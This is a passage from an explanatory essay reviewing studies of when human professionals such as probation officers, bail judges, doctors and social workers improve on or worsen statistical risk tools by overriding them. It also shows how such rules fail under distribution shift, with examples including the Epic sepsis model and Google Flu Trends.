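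Guay and Parent (2018), in *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk*, studied a Canadian sample in which, unusually, most overrides lowered the risk rating. Upward and downward changes had different results, but Cohen and colleagues report that the AUC fell among the overridden offenders overall. Overrides did not improve tools for young offenders either. Parent, Bilodeau and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI*, found no gain in accuracy in Quebec, where clinicians changed almost a third of the tool's ratings. In *Clinical Override Use With the Youth Level of Service/Case Management Inventory* (2023), officers overrode the tool for 10.8% of 1,259 young people, and its accuracy for that group fell to chance level.

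The table gives override rates and directions. The figures for Wormith's and Guay's samples are those that Cohen and colleagues report.

| Study | People assessed | Share overridden | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 259,571 | 10.6% | over 99% upward |
| Wormith and colleagues, sex offences | 1,905 | 35.1% | mostly upward |
| Wormith and colleagues, other offences | 24,245 | 15.1% | mostly upward |
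| Guay and Parent | 3,646 | 6.5% | 93 upward, 144 downward |
| Parent and colleagues | 597 | 32.5% | about 93% upward |

Override rates vary widely between places that use similar tools, which is hard to explain if officers are responding to rare and obvious facts. The harm from overrides varies too. In a study of 11,008 young people in Ohio, which Cohen and colleagues also summarise, officers overrode 7% of the tool's verdicts, and the loss of accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance.

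### Bail judges

Bail decisions allow a better test, because judges override in both directions and may by law consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested again before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025) covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm scores each defendant and recommends release or detention. The judge sees the scores and the recommendation, along with facts the algorithm does not use, such as homelessness, the details of the charge or a warning from a pretrial officer. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

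A lenient judge may see more misconduct than a strict one even if both are equally good at judging risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For example, they compared a judge who releases 80% of defendants with a policy of releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores. The judge's overrides did harm if the people the judge released had a higher misconduct rate than the people the algorithm would have released. The two rates are the same for a judge who is stricter than the algorithm but ranks defendants in the same order.

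A is hard to find because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, and nobody knows what they would have done. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on how many of the detained defendants, from none to all, would have misbehaved.

Angelova and colleagues solved this using the court's rota. Judges work in shifts, so people arrested at the same time are assigned to judges almost at random, and the judges see similar mixes of people. Some judges release almost everyone whose score is below a given cut-off, so few of their outcomes are missing and their misconduct rate is close to the true rate for everyone below the cut-off. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those released, drew a line through the points, and extended it to a release rate of 100%. This estimated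 the misconduct rate if everyone below the cut-off went free. They repeated this for a range of cut-offs, which gave them A for every judge.

They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10% did better. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

About 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. The totals show how this could happen. Judges detained about 17% of defendants, and the misconduct rate among those they released was 15.9%. The estimated rate if they had released everybody was 14.7%. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the detained defendants were safer than the released ones. Some defendants stayed in jail because they couldn't pay the bail that the judge had set, and a lack of money is a poor measure of danger. But the 14.7% could easily be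 wrong by a point or two, so the 69% is much less certain than the 90%.

The main result held up under several checks. When the researchers extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best case for the rest, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Luck doesn't explain the differences between judges, since a judge's performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64. The algorithm was a fairly simple points system, and the share of judges who did worse rose to 95% when they were compared with a more sophisticated machine-learning model.

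### Hiring managers and doctors

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) examined 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. According to NBER's summary of the study, *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, managers learned whether each applicant was in the top, middle or bottom group on the test. The firms encouraged managers to use this information but left the decision to them. Introducing the test lengthened the average worker's stay in the job by about 15%.

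A manager makes an exception by, for example, hiring someone from the middle group while an applicant from the top group is still available. Hoffman and colleagues found that, among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner on average. If managers had made exceptions because they noticed something good in an interview, those workers should have stayed at least as long. Managers might also want things other than long stays, so this is weaker evidence of error than the bail study, where the law fixes the goal.

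Angelova and colleagues cite similar evidence from medicine. A 2021 study by Jason Abaluck and others looked at patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Doctors often departed from the treatment guidelines, but measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment did not justify most of these departures.

### Causes of false exceptions

Many overrides rest on facts that the rule already includes. Federal probation officers had to write down their reasons for discretionary overrides, and the most common reason, in about a quarter of cases, was drug or alcohol abuse, which the federal tool already measures. Cohen and colleagues found that more than half of the reasons referred to something in the tool, such as criminal history, unemployment or bad company. An officer who raises a person's level because of a long criminal record counts that record twice, because it has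 already raised the score. Such cases are not broken-leg exceptions, because the rule already includes the fact behind the override.

The officers may have thought that the tool gave these facts too little weight. That objection would apply to everyone with the same record, and anyone who can show that it's true should revise the rule. Similarly, among defendants with the same risk score, bail judges were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release those on probation or parole, even though the algorithm already included this fact.

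People also give too much weight to facts that the rule leaves out for good reason. Angelova and colleagues found that the weaker group of judges was much less likely than the stronger group to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact did much to predict misconduct. The weaker group was also more willing to release people with aggravating factors in their files, although those factors did predict misconduct. Wormith and colleagues likewise found that assessors changed risk levels because of characteristics unrelated to risk.

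Angelova and colleagues built a model of the judges' habits, using only the facts that the algorithm also had. The weaker judges did worse than this model, much as Goldberg's clinicians did worse than the equations that imitated them. Whatever else these judges noticed in a case made their decisions less accurate.

Recent dramatic events can make an ordinary case look like an exception. Some judges heard the case of a defendant who had been arrested for a killing or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Such a case is almost no evidence about the next, unrelated defendant, and usually a different judge had released the person arrested. Yet the judges' release rate fell by 5.4 percentage points over their next four shifts, before returning to normal. They mainly became stricter with people whom the algorithm rated as low-risk. If they had been detaining the right people,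 misconduct among those they released should have fallen, but it fell by a statistically insignificant 0.1 points. Release rates fell most for non-white defendants, by 10 points. The stronger judges didn't react detectably.

Professionals seldom get the feedback that would correct these habits. Judges, like parole boards, can't find out how the people they kept in jail would have behaved. Upward overrides in probation are even harder to learn from. If an officer moves a man to the top supervision level and he offends, the officer seems to have been right about him. If he doesn't offend, the extra supervision seems to have worked. The officer can remember either outcome as a success, so neither looks like a false exception. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular reports on released defendants who went on to misbehave. These might help, though they would leave out the people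 judges had wrongly detained.

### Whether closer supervision hides good overrides

A defender of the probation officers could say that their overrides changed the outcome. Suppose an officer correctly sees that a man with a low score is dangerous, moves him to the top level of supervision and watches him closely. If the supervision prevents a crime, the data will show a man at the top level who wasn't arrested, so a good override will look like a false exception.

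Cohen and colleagues reply that the overall arrest rate of overridden people was 15.0% under both the original and the adjusted levels. This reply doesn't work, because the two figures describe the same 27,480 people sorted in two ways and would have been equal even if supervision had halved the number of arrests.

Other figures in their paper are better evidence. Of the people whom officers moved into the top level, 16.9% had a new arrest within two years. The paper's regression, which matches them with similar people who were not overridden, implies a rate of about 39% for people whose scores put them at the top level. Both groups were supposed to get the most intensive supervision, so supervision can hardly explain such a large gap. The overridden people were much less dangerous than their new level implied.

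They could still have been somewhat more dangerous than their original level implied. The same regression allows a rough comparison with similar people whom officers left where the tool had put them:

| Level given by the tool | New arrests, overridden people | New arrests, similar people not overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.0% | about 6% |
| Low/moderate | 18.7% | about 18% |
| Moderate | 27.9% | about 29% |

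Cohen and colleagues describe a 2016 study of 58,524 federal assessments. It found that when officers overrode people's risk levels, those people reoffended about as often as others with the same original level. If the extra supervision had no effect on arrests, the officers had noticed nothing about these people as a group that helped predict reoffending.

If the extra supervision did prevent arrests, some of the overrides were better than they look. Suppose it prevented a third of arrests. Without it, the overridden people with low scores would have had an arrest rate of about 10.5%, well above the 6% of their peers, and officers would have been right to worry about them. But 10.5% is still below the usual rate for the next level up, and officers moved nearly half of these people straight to the top level. Closer supervision may also uncover crimes that would otherwise go unnoticed, which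 would make the overrides look better than they were. So officers may have had some skill in choosing whom to worry about, but the possible effect of supervision doesn't justify how far they moved people.

### Whether overrides express caution

Another defence is that an override isn't always a prediction. An officer may agree that a man will probably not reoffend and still want to watch him closely, because a mistake would be terrible. Ansbro (2010), in *Nuts and Bolts of Risk Assessment*, found that when practitioners' judgement conflicted with actuarial information, they were more likely to override a low-risk verdict than a high-risk one. She calls this the precautionary principle. *Betting Against the Odds*, which covers 15,744 offenders in Quebec, attributes the rare overrides there to a perceived gap between predicting a person's risk and managing it. Some US officers overrode the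 tool for administrative reasons, such as the extra work required when a person had to wear a location monitor.

Professionals may also override a recommendation to protect themselves. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright thinks that recommendations may change the consequences of a decision for the judge. A judge who followed a lenient recommendation can point to it if the defendant commits a crime. A judge who overrides a recommendation to release may therefore be avoiding blame, without believing that the algorithm is wrong about the defendant.

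Caution probably explains why so many overrides raise the risk level, but not why officers choose so poorly whose level to raise. An officer who was equally cautious about everyone would raise all the levels together, leaving the ranking of offenders unchanged. An officer who is more cautious about some people than about others with the same score must believe either that they are more likely to offend or that their offences would be worse.

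The second belief is reasonable for sex offenders, and a study that counts arrests of any kind could fail to test it. But overrides don't seem to have helped predict the feared offences either. Cohen and colleagues summarise a Canadian study of young people in which officers raised the risk level of 74% of those with sexual offences. The adjusted levels predicted later sexual offences less well than the original ones.

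The bail study deals with caution more directly. It compares each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so judges are not marked down for being strict. Angelova and colleagues also considered whether some judges cared more about serious crimes than about missed court dates. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm, almost the same share as before.

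### Limits on overriding

Cohen and colleagues considered a ban on overrides and decided against it. Officers who can't change a risk level openly might enter false answers to get the score they want, or supervise low-risk people more closely than their level requires. Developers of risk tools have suggested limiting overrides to 10% of cases, or even 2–3%. A limit would reduce the number of false exceptions, but it would improve accuracy only if officers gave up their worst overrides first. These studies don't show that officers know which of their overrides are the worst.

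Many governments nevertheless rely on human oversight as a safeguard. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions. Green concludes that most of the research suggests people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies can create a false sense of security about bad algorithms. He doesn't want to leave decisions to the algorithms alone. He proposes requiring agencies to publish their reasons for using an algorithm, including evidence that the planned human oversight works, and to get public approval before they start using it.

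## When people do spot real exceptions

Overriding a rule usually makes decisions worse, but some people do better than the rule when they override it. Some of the best evidence comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff saw the wrong risk scores for some families because of a computer fault.

### A fault at a child-welfare hotline

When somebody reports possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. In August 2016 the county gave its workers a statistical tool that uses public records about the family, such as earlier welfare cases and criminal history. The tool estimates how likely each child is to enter care or be the subject of another report, and shows the family's highest score on a scale from 1 to 20. If any child's score for entering care is 18 or more, the screen labels an investigation "mandatory", although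 a worker can still decline it with a supervisor's approval.

The county later discovered that the tool's database searches had wrongly returned zeros for some facts, so a family with a long record could look as if it had none. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out what the scores should have been and checked how workers had handled 11,802 reports. Researchers could not ethically have created this situation as an experiment, because they would have had to give workers false information about real children.

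Workers noticed many of the families whose risk the tool understated. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent an investigator to almost 60% of the families whose score was too low and to about 30% of the others. What the investigators found suggests that these were good choices. They opened a case for more than half of the families they visited in this range whose score was too low, and for 15% of the others they visited.

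Workers were worse at noticing overstated risk, and did so only among the highest scores. They investigated 66% of all reports that carried the "mandatory" label and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. In other words, they rejected 43% of the wrong labels and a little under 34% of the right ones. That is a ratio of about 1.3 or somewhat more, which would improve accuracy only if a large share of the labels were wrong. (Rejecting a correct label isn't always a mistake, though, since an investigator may have visited the family recently.)

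The "right" score in this study is the score the tool would have given without the fault. Workers could open the records the tool had misread, and they knew what the caller had said. The study therefore shows that people can catch a malfunctioning rule, which is easier than improving on one that works. A worker who ignored the score and read the file would have produced much the same pattern, but workers didn't ignore the score completely. After the tool arrived, the share of the highest-risk families they investigated rose from 58% to 71%, while the overall share investigated stayed at about 45%.

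De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers still had the original records and had learned the job before the tool existed. They leave open whether staff who had always worked with a score would do as well.

Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, estimated that the same tool on its own would have sent investigators to 67.9% of reported Black children and 50.0% of white children. Workers using the tool investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, which cut the gap from 17.9 points to 7.1. A smaller gap doesn't prove that the decisions were more accurate. In a first analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%, but the order reversed after the county supplied corrected data, with 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the workers. Stapleton and colleagues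 no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate.

### A randomised trial of a similar tool

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together*, measured harm to children directly in a trial at another American child-protection agency. The trial covered 4,681 children and randomly selected the families for which teams of social workers could see a risk score. Children in those families later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of families overall.

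The teams achieved this by choosing better among high-scoring children, not by following the score. They investigated these children no more often than teams without the tool did. When they decided against investigating a child with the highest possible score, they were in effect overriding the tool. Such children went on to suffer harm 0.1 standard deviations above the average, on an index built from hospital visits, compared with almost 0.6 when teams didn't have the tool. The improvement just misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

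The teams' notes suggest how they used the score. Teams that could see it wrote more often about custody, siblings, and recent changes in the family. The score used only the family's history, not the current report. The agency chose this design partly so that workers would know where their own information mattered.

No group in the trial left decisions to the tool alone, so Grimon and Mills had to estimate how well it would have done, using assumptions that favoured it. Under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps, workers with the tool did slightly better than this estimate, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The trial therefore provides good evidence that seeing a score improves workers' decisions, but weaker evidence that workers with the score decide better than the tool would alone.

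### The judges who beat the algorithm

Most of the 62 bail judges did worse than the algorithm, but about 10% did better. Angelova and colleagues couldn't confidently identify these judges, so they compared two groups. The weaker group contained every judge with at least a 90% estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm, and the stronger group contained everyone else. Although the stronger group could include judges who were probably worse than the algorithm, its misconduct rate was still 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, while the weaker group's was 3.5 points above it.

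The stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar scores and criminal records. The stronger judges seem to have done better because of how they used facts outside the algorithm. Only they outperformed the researchers' model of how they usually decided, which suggests that they had noticed something useful that the model could not capture.

The stronger judges probably got their extra information from a written report rather than from defendants' faces. Judges usually decided from this report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes. The report included facts that the algorithm ignored, such as a pretrial officer's note about mental illness. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger ones gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to demographic facts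 such as race. The survey was small and these differences are only about twice their standard errors, but the court records are consistent with them. Among defendants with the same risk score, the stronger judges demanded money bail about 10 percentage points less often than the weaker judges, imposed drug and alcohol conditions 9 points more often, and ordered supervision 13 points more often.

If a condition such as drug treatment prevents some arrests, a judge who orders it will have a lower misconduct rate even without being better at predicting who is dangerous. The comparison with the algorithm counts only whether the judge released the defendant, so the benefit of treatment would look like better choices about whom to release. Some of the stronger judges' advantage may therefore come from knowing how to address a defendant's problem.

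### A test for knowledge the rule lacks

Comparing experts' accuracy with an algorithm's is a poor way to find out whether the experts know something extra, because they may handle the other facts badly. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an outcome is the sum of two numbers, X and U, plus random noise. An algorithm sees only X but uses it precisely. An expert sees both numbers but notices only whether each is positive or negative, and does so inconsistently. The expert can easily be less accurate than the algorithm, even though nothing in the algorithm's data could replace what the expert knows about U.

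Their test looks for this kind of knowledge. Let X now stand for all the facts available to the rule, Y for the outcome, and Ŷ for the expert's prediction. If the expert knows nothing useful beyond X, then Y and Ŷ are independent among cases with the same X. Statisticians write this as

Y ⫫ Ŷ | X.

The test checks whether this is true by shuffling the expert's decisions:

1. Pair up cases in which the facts available to the rule are identical, or as close as possible.
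2. Toss a coin for each pair, and on heads swap the expert's two decisions.
3. Count the errors in the shuffled data.
4. Repeat this many times, and see how often the shuffled decisions are at least as accurate as the real ones.

An expert with no extra knowledge should do about as well after the shuffle as before it. If shuffling nearly always adds errors, the expert must be telling apart cases that the rule treats the same.

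Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk, adds up points for facts such as blood pressure and pulse. The researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine of the score's inputs. In 956 pairs, swapping the doctors' two decisions made no difference to the number of errors. In 42 of the other 44, the doctors had admitted the patient who turned out to need it and sent the other home. None of the 1,000 shuffled versions of the data matched the doctors' real accuracy.

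Yet simple cut-offs on the score did about as well as the doctors, or better:

| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Serious cases admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Everyone scoring above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% |
| Everyone scoring above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Everyone scoring above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

The doctors admitted nearly everybody, so they had little chance to use what they knew. A hospital might do better by following a cut-off and asking doctors to speak up about patients near it. The test can't show whether that would work, because it detects doctors' knowledge but doesn't measure the gain from a particular override policy.

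The 42-to-2 result may also make the doctors' judgement look somewhat better than it was. A case counted as serious if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or came back within 30 days of going home. Admitted patients have more opportunity to receive urgent treatment, so admission itself could make a case count as serious. At these hospitals a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided on treatment, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

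*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of the test to college advising. In a trial at Georgia State University, software flagged students at risk and five specially trained advisers decided how to help. The advisers recorded 5,269 meetings and chose from 20 kinds of intervention, such as correcting a student's timetable or suggesting career counselling. For five of these kinds, the advisers' choices were related to students' later grades or persistence in ways that the recorded background facts did not explain. From this, the researchers estimate that two in three interventions were plausibly "expertly targeted".

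The advisers' notes mention money troubles, career goals and personal circumstances, none of which would have been in the software's data. But passing the test is only a necessary condition for expert targeting, not proof of it. Schechtman and colleagues show that no analysis of such records could prove it, because an intervention may change the outcome the adviser was trying to anticipate. The students in the programme did graduate more often, by 7 percentage points after six years, but the programme ran at eleven institutions and only Georgia State saw a significant benefit.

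### Forecasts, new products and boxes

Businesses produce many forecasts that managers can adjust, and they soon find out what sold. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) reviews several studies of such adjustments. In a 2009 study of demand forecasts, Robert Fildes and colleagues found that whether an adjustment improved the forecast depended on the company and on the adjustment's size and direction.

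Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a car parts retailer. Its merchants overrode 71.24% of an automated tool's recommendations, and this reduced profitability by 5.77%. The overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing, but lowered it for products in decline. Kesavan and Kushwaha argue that the merchants' knowledge of the market was worth more for the growing products, where the tool had little sales history, than for the older ones, where it had a long record to learn from.

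In a study of Alibaba's warehouses, also in Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's review, an algorithm recommended a box for each order without accounting for whether the goods could be folded or squashed. Packers could see when a soft item would fit into a smaller box, and used one. They sometimes switched to larger boxes too, perhaps to save themselves effort. The researchers then changed the recommendations for orders that packers were likely to override, which reduced overrides by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

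### How the successes compare with a broken leg

Most of the successes meet only some of Meehl's four conditions:

| Fact outside the rule or its score | Can anyone check it? | Does it almost settle the outcome? | Same effect in every case? | Free of doubtful theory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family records that the hotline's tool misread | Yes | No | Probably not | Yes |
| A defendant's addiction, mental illness or poverty | Partly | No | No | Partly |
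| A bleeding patient's use of blood thinners | Yes | No | Probably not | Yes |
| A student's money troubles | Partly | No | No | Mostly |
| Growing demand for a new car part | Partly | No | Unclear | Mostly |
| A soft item that fits a smaller box | Yes | Yes | Nearly | Yes |

(Blood thinners are Alur and colleagues' example of what a doctor might learn from a patient. The test doesn't reveal which facts the doctors actually used.)

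Only the soft item comes close to a broken leg. The hotline's family records are a special case because they were supposed to be in the tool and were left out by accident. The other facts change the odds but aren't decisive, though they can still justify an override when the rule's prediction is uncertain. If a rule gives a 0.55 chance of success, a fact slightly more than 1.2 times as common among failures as among successes would reverse the prediction. At 0.9, the fact would have to be more than nine times as common. Meehl's conditions describe exceptions that are safe to make against almost any rule, but people can also make useful smaller corrections where the rule is weak.

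The people who successfully overrode a rule mostly had concrete facts it lacked, and some knew what it lacked. The social workers knew that their score was based only on family history, and the packers could see that the algorithm had not accounted for softness. The probation officers, by contrast, often relied on facts their tool already included.

Organisations could revise their rules to include some of the missing facts. A hospital could add blood-thinner use to its score, at least for patients who can say what they take. Angelova and colleagues likewise suggest giving algorithms the private information that the stronger judges used.

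### Whether good exception-spotters can be identified in advance

An organisation that wanted to let only its best people override a rule would have trouble identifying them from their CVs. Angelova and colleagues tested whether eight traits predicted which judges belonged to the stronger group. Years of experience, political affiliation, gender, race, a law degree, a past as a prosecutor and the frequency of overrides did not. The groups seem to have differed in how they used notes on mental illness, which is hard to predict from these traits. With only 62 judges, though, the study could have missed a modest relationship.

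The exception was former police officers, who were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group. This could easily be a coincidence, since with eight independent tests there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one will look significant by luck.

Past results are a better guide, since the judges' earlier performance predicted their later performance. If a judge's early record predicted a misconduct rate one point above the algorithm's, the later rate was on average 0.69 points above it. But individual judges' records are very noisy. The average judge in the study handled about 610 cases and released about 510 people. With a misconduct rate of around 16%, chance typically moves a judge's result by about 1.6 percentage points, which is as large as the stronger group's advantage over the algorithm. Halving that noise would take four times as many cases. A court could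 use such records to choose a group of judges who would probably do better than average, but it couldn't be confident about any one of them.

Identifying the cases where overrides help may be easier than identifying the people who are good at making them. The car-parts retailer could let its merchants override recommendations for growing products and require them to follow the tool for declining ones, without deciding which merchants were talented. A child-protection agency can tell its staff exactly what a score leaves out.

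A limit on overrides may also encourage people to save them for important cases. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, work out how a caseworker should use a fixed number of overrides. With one override left and two cases to come, she should use it on the first case only if the gain is at least as large as the average gain she can expect from the second. Suppose nine in ten cases offer a gain of 1 and one in ten offers 100. The average is 10.9, so she should wait unless the first case offers 100. If every case offers a gain between 8 and 12, she has much less reason to wait.

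The calculation assumes that the caseworker can recognise a large gain. In records from homelessness services in St. Louis, Pokharel and colleagues found that departures from the usual assignments were most common on Mondays and early in the financial year. Staffing and intake schedules could explain this pattern, but there is no obvious reason why truly exceptional cases would arrive more often on Mondays.

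## What happens to a rule when the world changes

Most of the studies that favour rules test them on cases much like the ones that produced them. A researcher fits an equation to some of a clinic's patients and tries it on other patients from the same clinic, which Grove and Meehl call cross-validation. They distinguish this from validity generalisation, which is how well the equation works in a different population. A critic of Meehl can accept all the cross-validation results and still doubt that a rule should be trusted as much in another city, or in ten years' time. A person might notice that conditions have changed, while a formula would keep using its old weights.

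The technical name for the problem is distribution shift, which means that people now apply a rule to cases that differ from the ones it was based on.

### Kinds of shift

Let x stand for the facts about a case, y for the outcome, p for probabilities among the old cases, and q for probabilities among the new ones.

In a covariate shift, the mix of cases changes, so the new distribution q(x) differs from the old p(x), but cases with the same facts turn out as they did before, so q(y | x) = p(y | x). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. What counts as a pedestrian hasn't changed, but most images are now dark and low in contrast. Accuracy falls if the new mix has more of the cases that the rule handles badly. Suppose a rule is right about 95% of easy cases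 and 65% of hard ones. If 80% of cases are easy, it is right 89% of the time. If only 20% are easy, it is right 71% of the time, even though its accuracy on each kind of case is unchanged.

The base rate can also change: an outcome becomes more or less common, while the people who have it look the same as before. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls this prior probability shift and defines it as q(y) ≠ p(y) with q(x | y) = p(x | y). Take a hypothetical checklist that, all year round, flags 80% of people with flu and 10% of people without it. In a winter week when 20% of a surgery's patients have flu, two in three of the flagged patients have it. In a summer week when 1% have flu, the figure is about 7%. A rule that gives every flagged patient a two-in-three chance of flu will therefore greatly overestimate their risk in summer.

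In a concept shift, the link between facts and outcome changes, so q(y | x) differs from p(y | x). *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* describes a model trained to predict COVID-19 deaths on patients from before there was a vaccine. Once vaccines were widely available, the model would dangerously overestimate the risk, because a patient of the same age with the same scan was much less likely to die.

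Actuarial rules are probably very vulnerable to changes in the link between facts and outcome. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) reports that this link often changes in tabular data, the kind most actuarial rules use, because tables leave out variables that matter. Leaving out vaccination status, for example, does no harm while nobody has had the vaccine, but a great deal of harm later. We may then learn little about the new setting from the old data.

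*A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* conjectures that different kinds of shift occur together more often than not. For example, a hospital that changes which patients are eligible for a programme may alter the mix of cases, the base rate and the link between predictors and outcome all at once.

### One wrong verdict or many

A broken leg makes the equation of Meehl's sociologist wrong about one man on one evening, and anyone can see the cast. If most households in town bought a television, the equation's forecasts would be too high for nearly everybody, but Professor X would still have the same age, subject and introversion score, and nothing about him would look unusual. His chance of going to the cinema might have fallen from 0.90 to 0.60, but no single evening could reveal this, so the sociologist would have to compare forecasts with attendance over many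 evenings.

A shift also changes who should override, because a less accurate rule is easier to improve on. The person in the earlier example, who caught half the errors and spoiled a tenth of the correct verdicts, made a 90% accurate rule worse. The same habits help once a shift has lowered the rule's accuracy far enough:

| Rule's accuracy | Correct verdicts in 1,000 cases | Errors corrected | Correct verdicts spoiled | Correct after overriding |
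|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900 | 50 | 90 | 860 |
| 75% | 750 | 125 | 75 | 800 |
| 60% | 600 | 200 | 60 | 740 |

The break-even point for this person is an accuracy of five in six, or about 83%.

The calculation assumes that the shift doesn't affect the person's skill. But it may, because the person learned the job on the old cases too. Suppose the rule is right 60% of the time, and the person now corrects only 40% of its errors and wrongly overturns 30% of its correct verdicts. Overriding the rule then lowers the number of correct verdicts from 600 to 580.

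The person also has to decide without knowing which row of the table applies. Overriding loses 40 correct verdicts per 1,000 if the rule is still 90% accurate and gains 140 if its accuracy has fallen to 60%. On these figures, overriding produces more correct verdicts on average only if the chance of such a shift is above 40/180, or about 22%. Finding out whether a shift has happened would be much better, because someone who starts overriding only after a real shift avoids the loss and keeps the gain.

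### Rules that failed in new conditions

The Epic Sepsis Model is a formula for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three outside evaluations covering 922,754 patients and found an AUC of 0.65. University of Michigan researchers measured 0.63 in one of those evaluations, published in 2021. At the cut-off they used, the model caught a third of the sepsis cases, and about seven in eight of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis.

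Only part of this gap is due to distribution shift. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic defined sepsis from billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise, so the gap partly reflects different definitions of sepsis. Differences between hospitals are clearer evidence of distribution shift. In another of the studies that Patel and colleagues pooled, the AUC ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72 across nine hospitals. All nine used the same model, so much of the variation probably came from differences in patients, treatment and record-keeping.

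Some rules work about as well in new settings as their developers reported. Epic's deterioration index, which predicts whether a patient on a ward will die or need intensive care, had a pooled AUC of 0.79 in outside tests, close to the 0.80 that Epic reported. But three of the five Epic models with pooled results scored below the range that Epic had reported.

Medical imaging has a similar history. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms, of which 81% were less accurate on outside data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 of AUC. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes a 2019 competition in diagnosing skin lesions. The best algorithm's balanced accuracy, which counts each diagnosis equally, fell from 82.0% on familiar kinds of images to 58.8% on a more varied set. It had particular difficulty with diagnoses that were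 absent from its training data. An algorithm faced with such a diagnosis may give a confident wrong answer without warning. These systems are old by AI standards, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems, but the fall of 23 points is close to the 30 in the worked example.

The pandemic changed hospitals within weeks. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from Epic's sepsis model before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Three weeks before that case, 9% of patients triggered an alert each day; three weeks after, 21% did. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients by then, yet daily alerts had risen by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. Nurses at the University of Michigan reported too many alerts, and the university paused them in April 2020.

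The study didn't measure accuracy, and many of the extra alerts may have been right. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Even a correct alert could be unhelpful, though, because many hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis, and COVID-19 is viral.

Unlike the doctor's news about Professor X, the nurses' complaint concerned a pattern across many patients, none of whom had to be an obvious exception. The university responded by stopping the alerts for everyone, which is closer to revising the rule than to overriding it.

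Google Flu Trends failed more slowly. It used Google searches to estimate how many visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness. Its engineers had chosen, from 50 million search terms, the ones that best fitted 1,152 data points from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. With so many terms and so few data points, some were bound to fit by coincidence, or because people searched for them in winter. The first version completely missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which didn't follow the usual season. Google updated the formula, but from August 2011 its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and in early 2013 they were more than double the CDC's figure.

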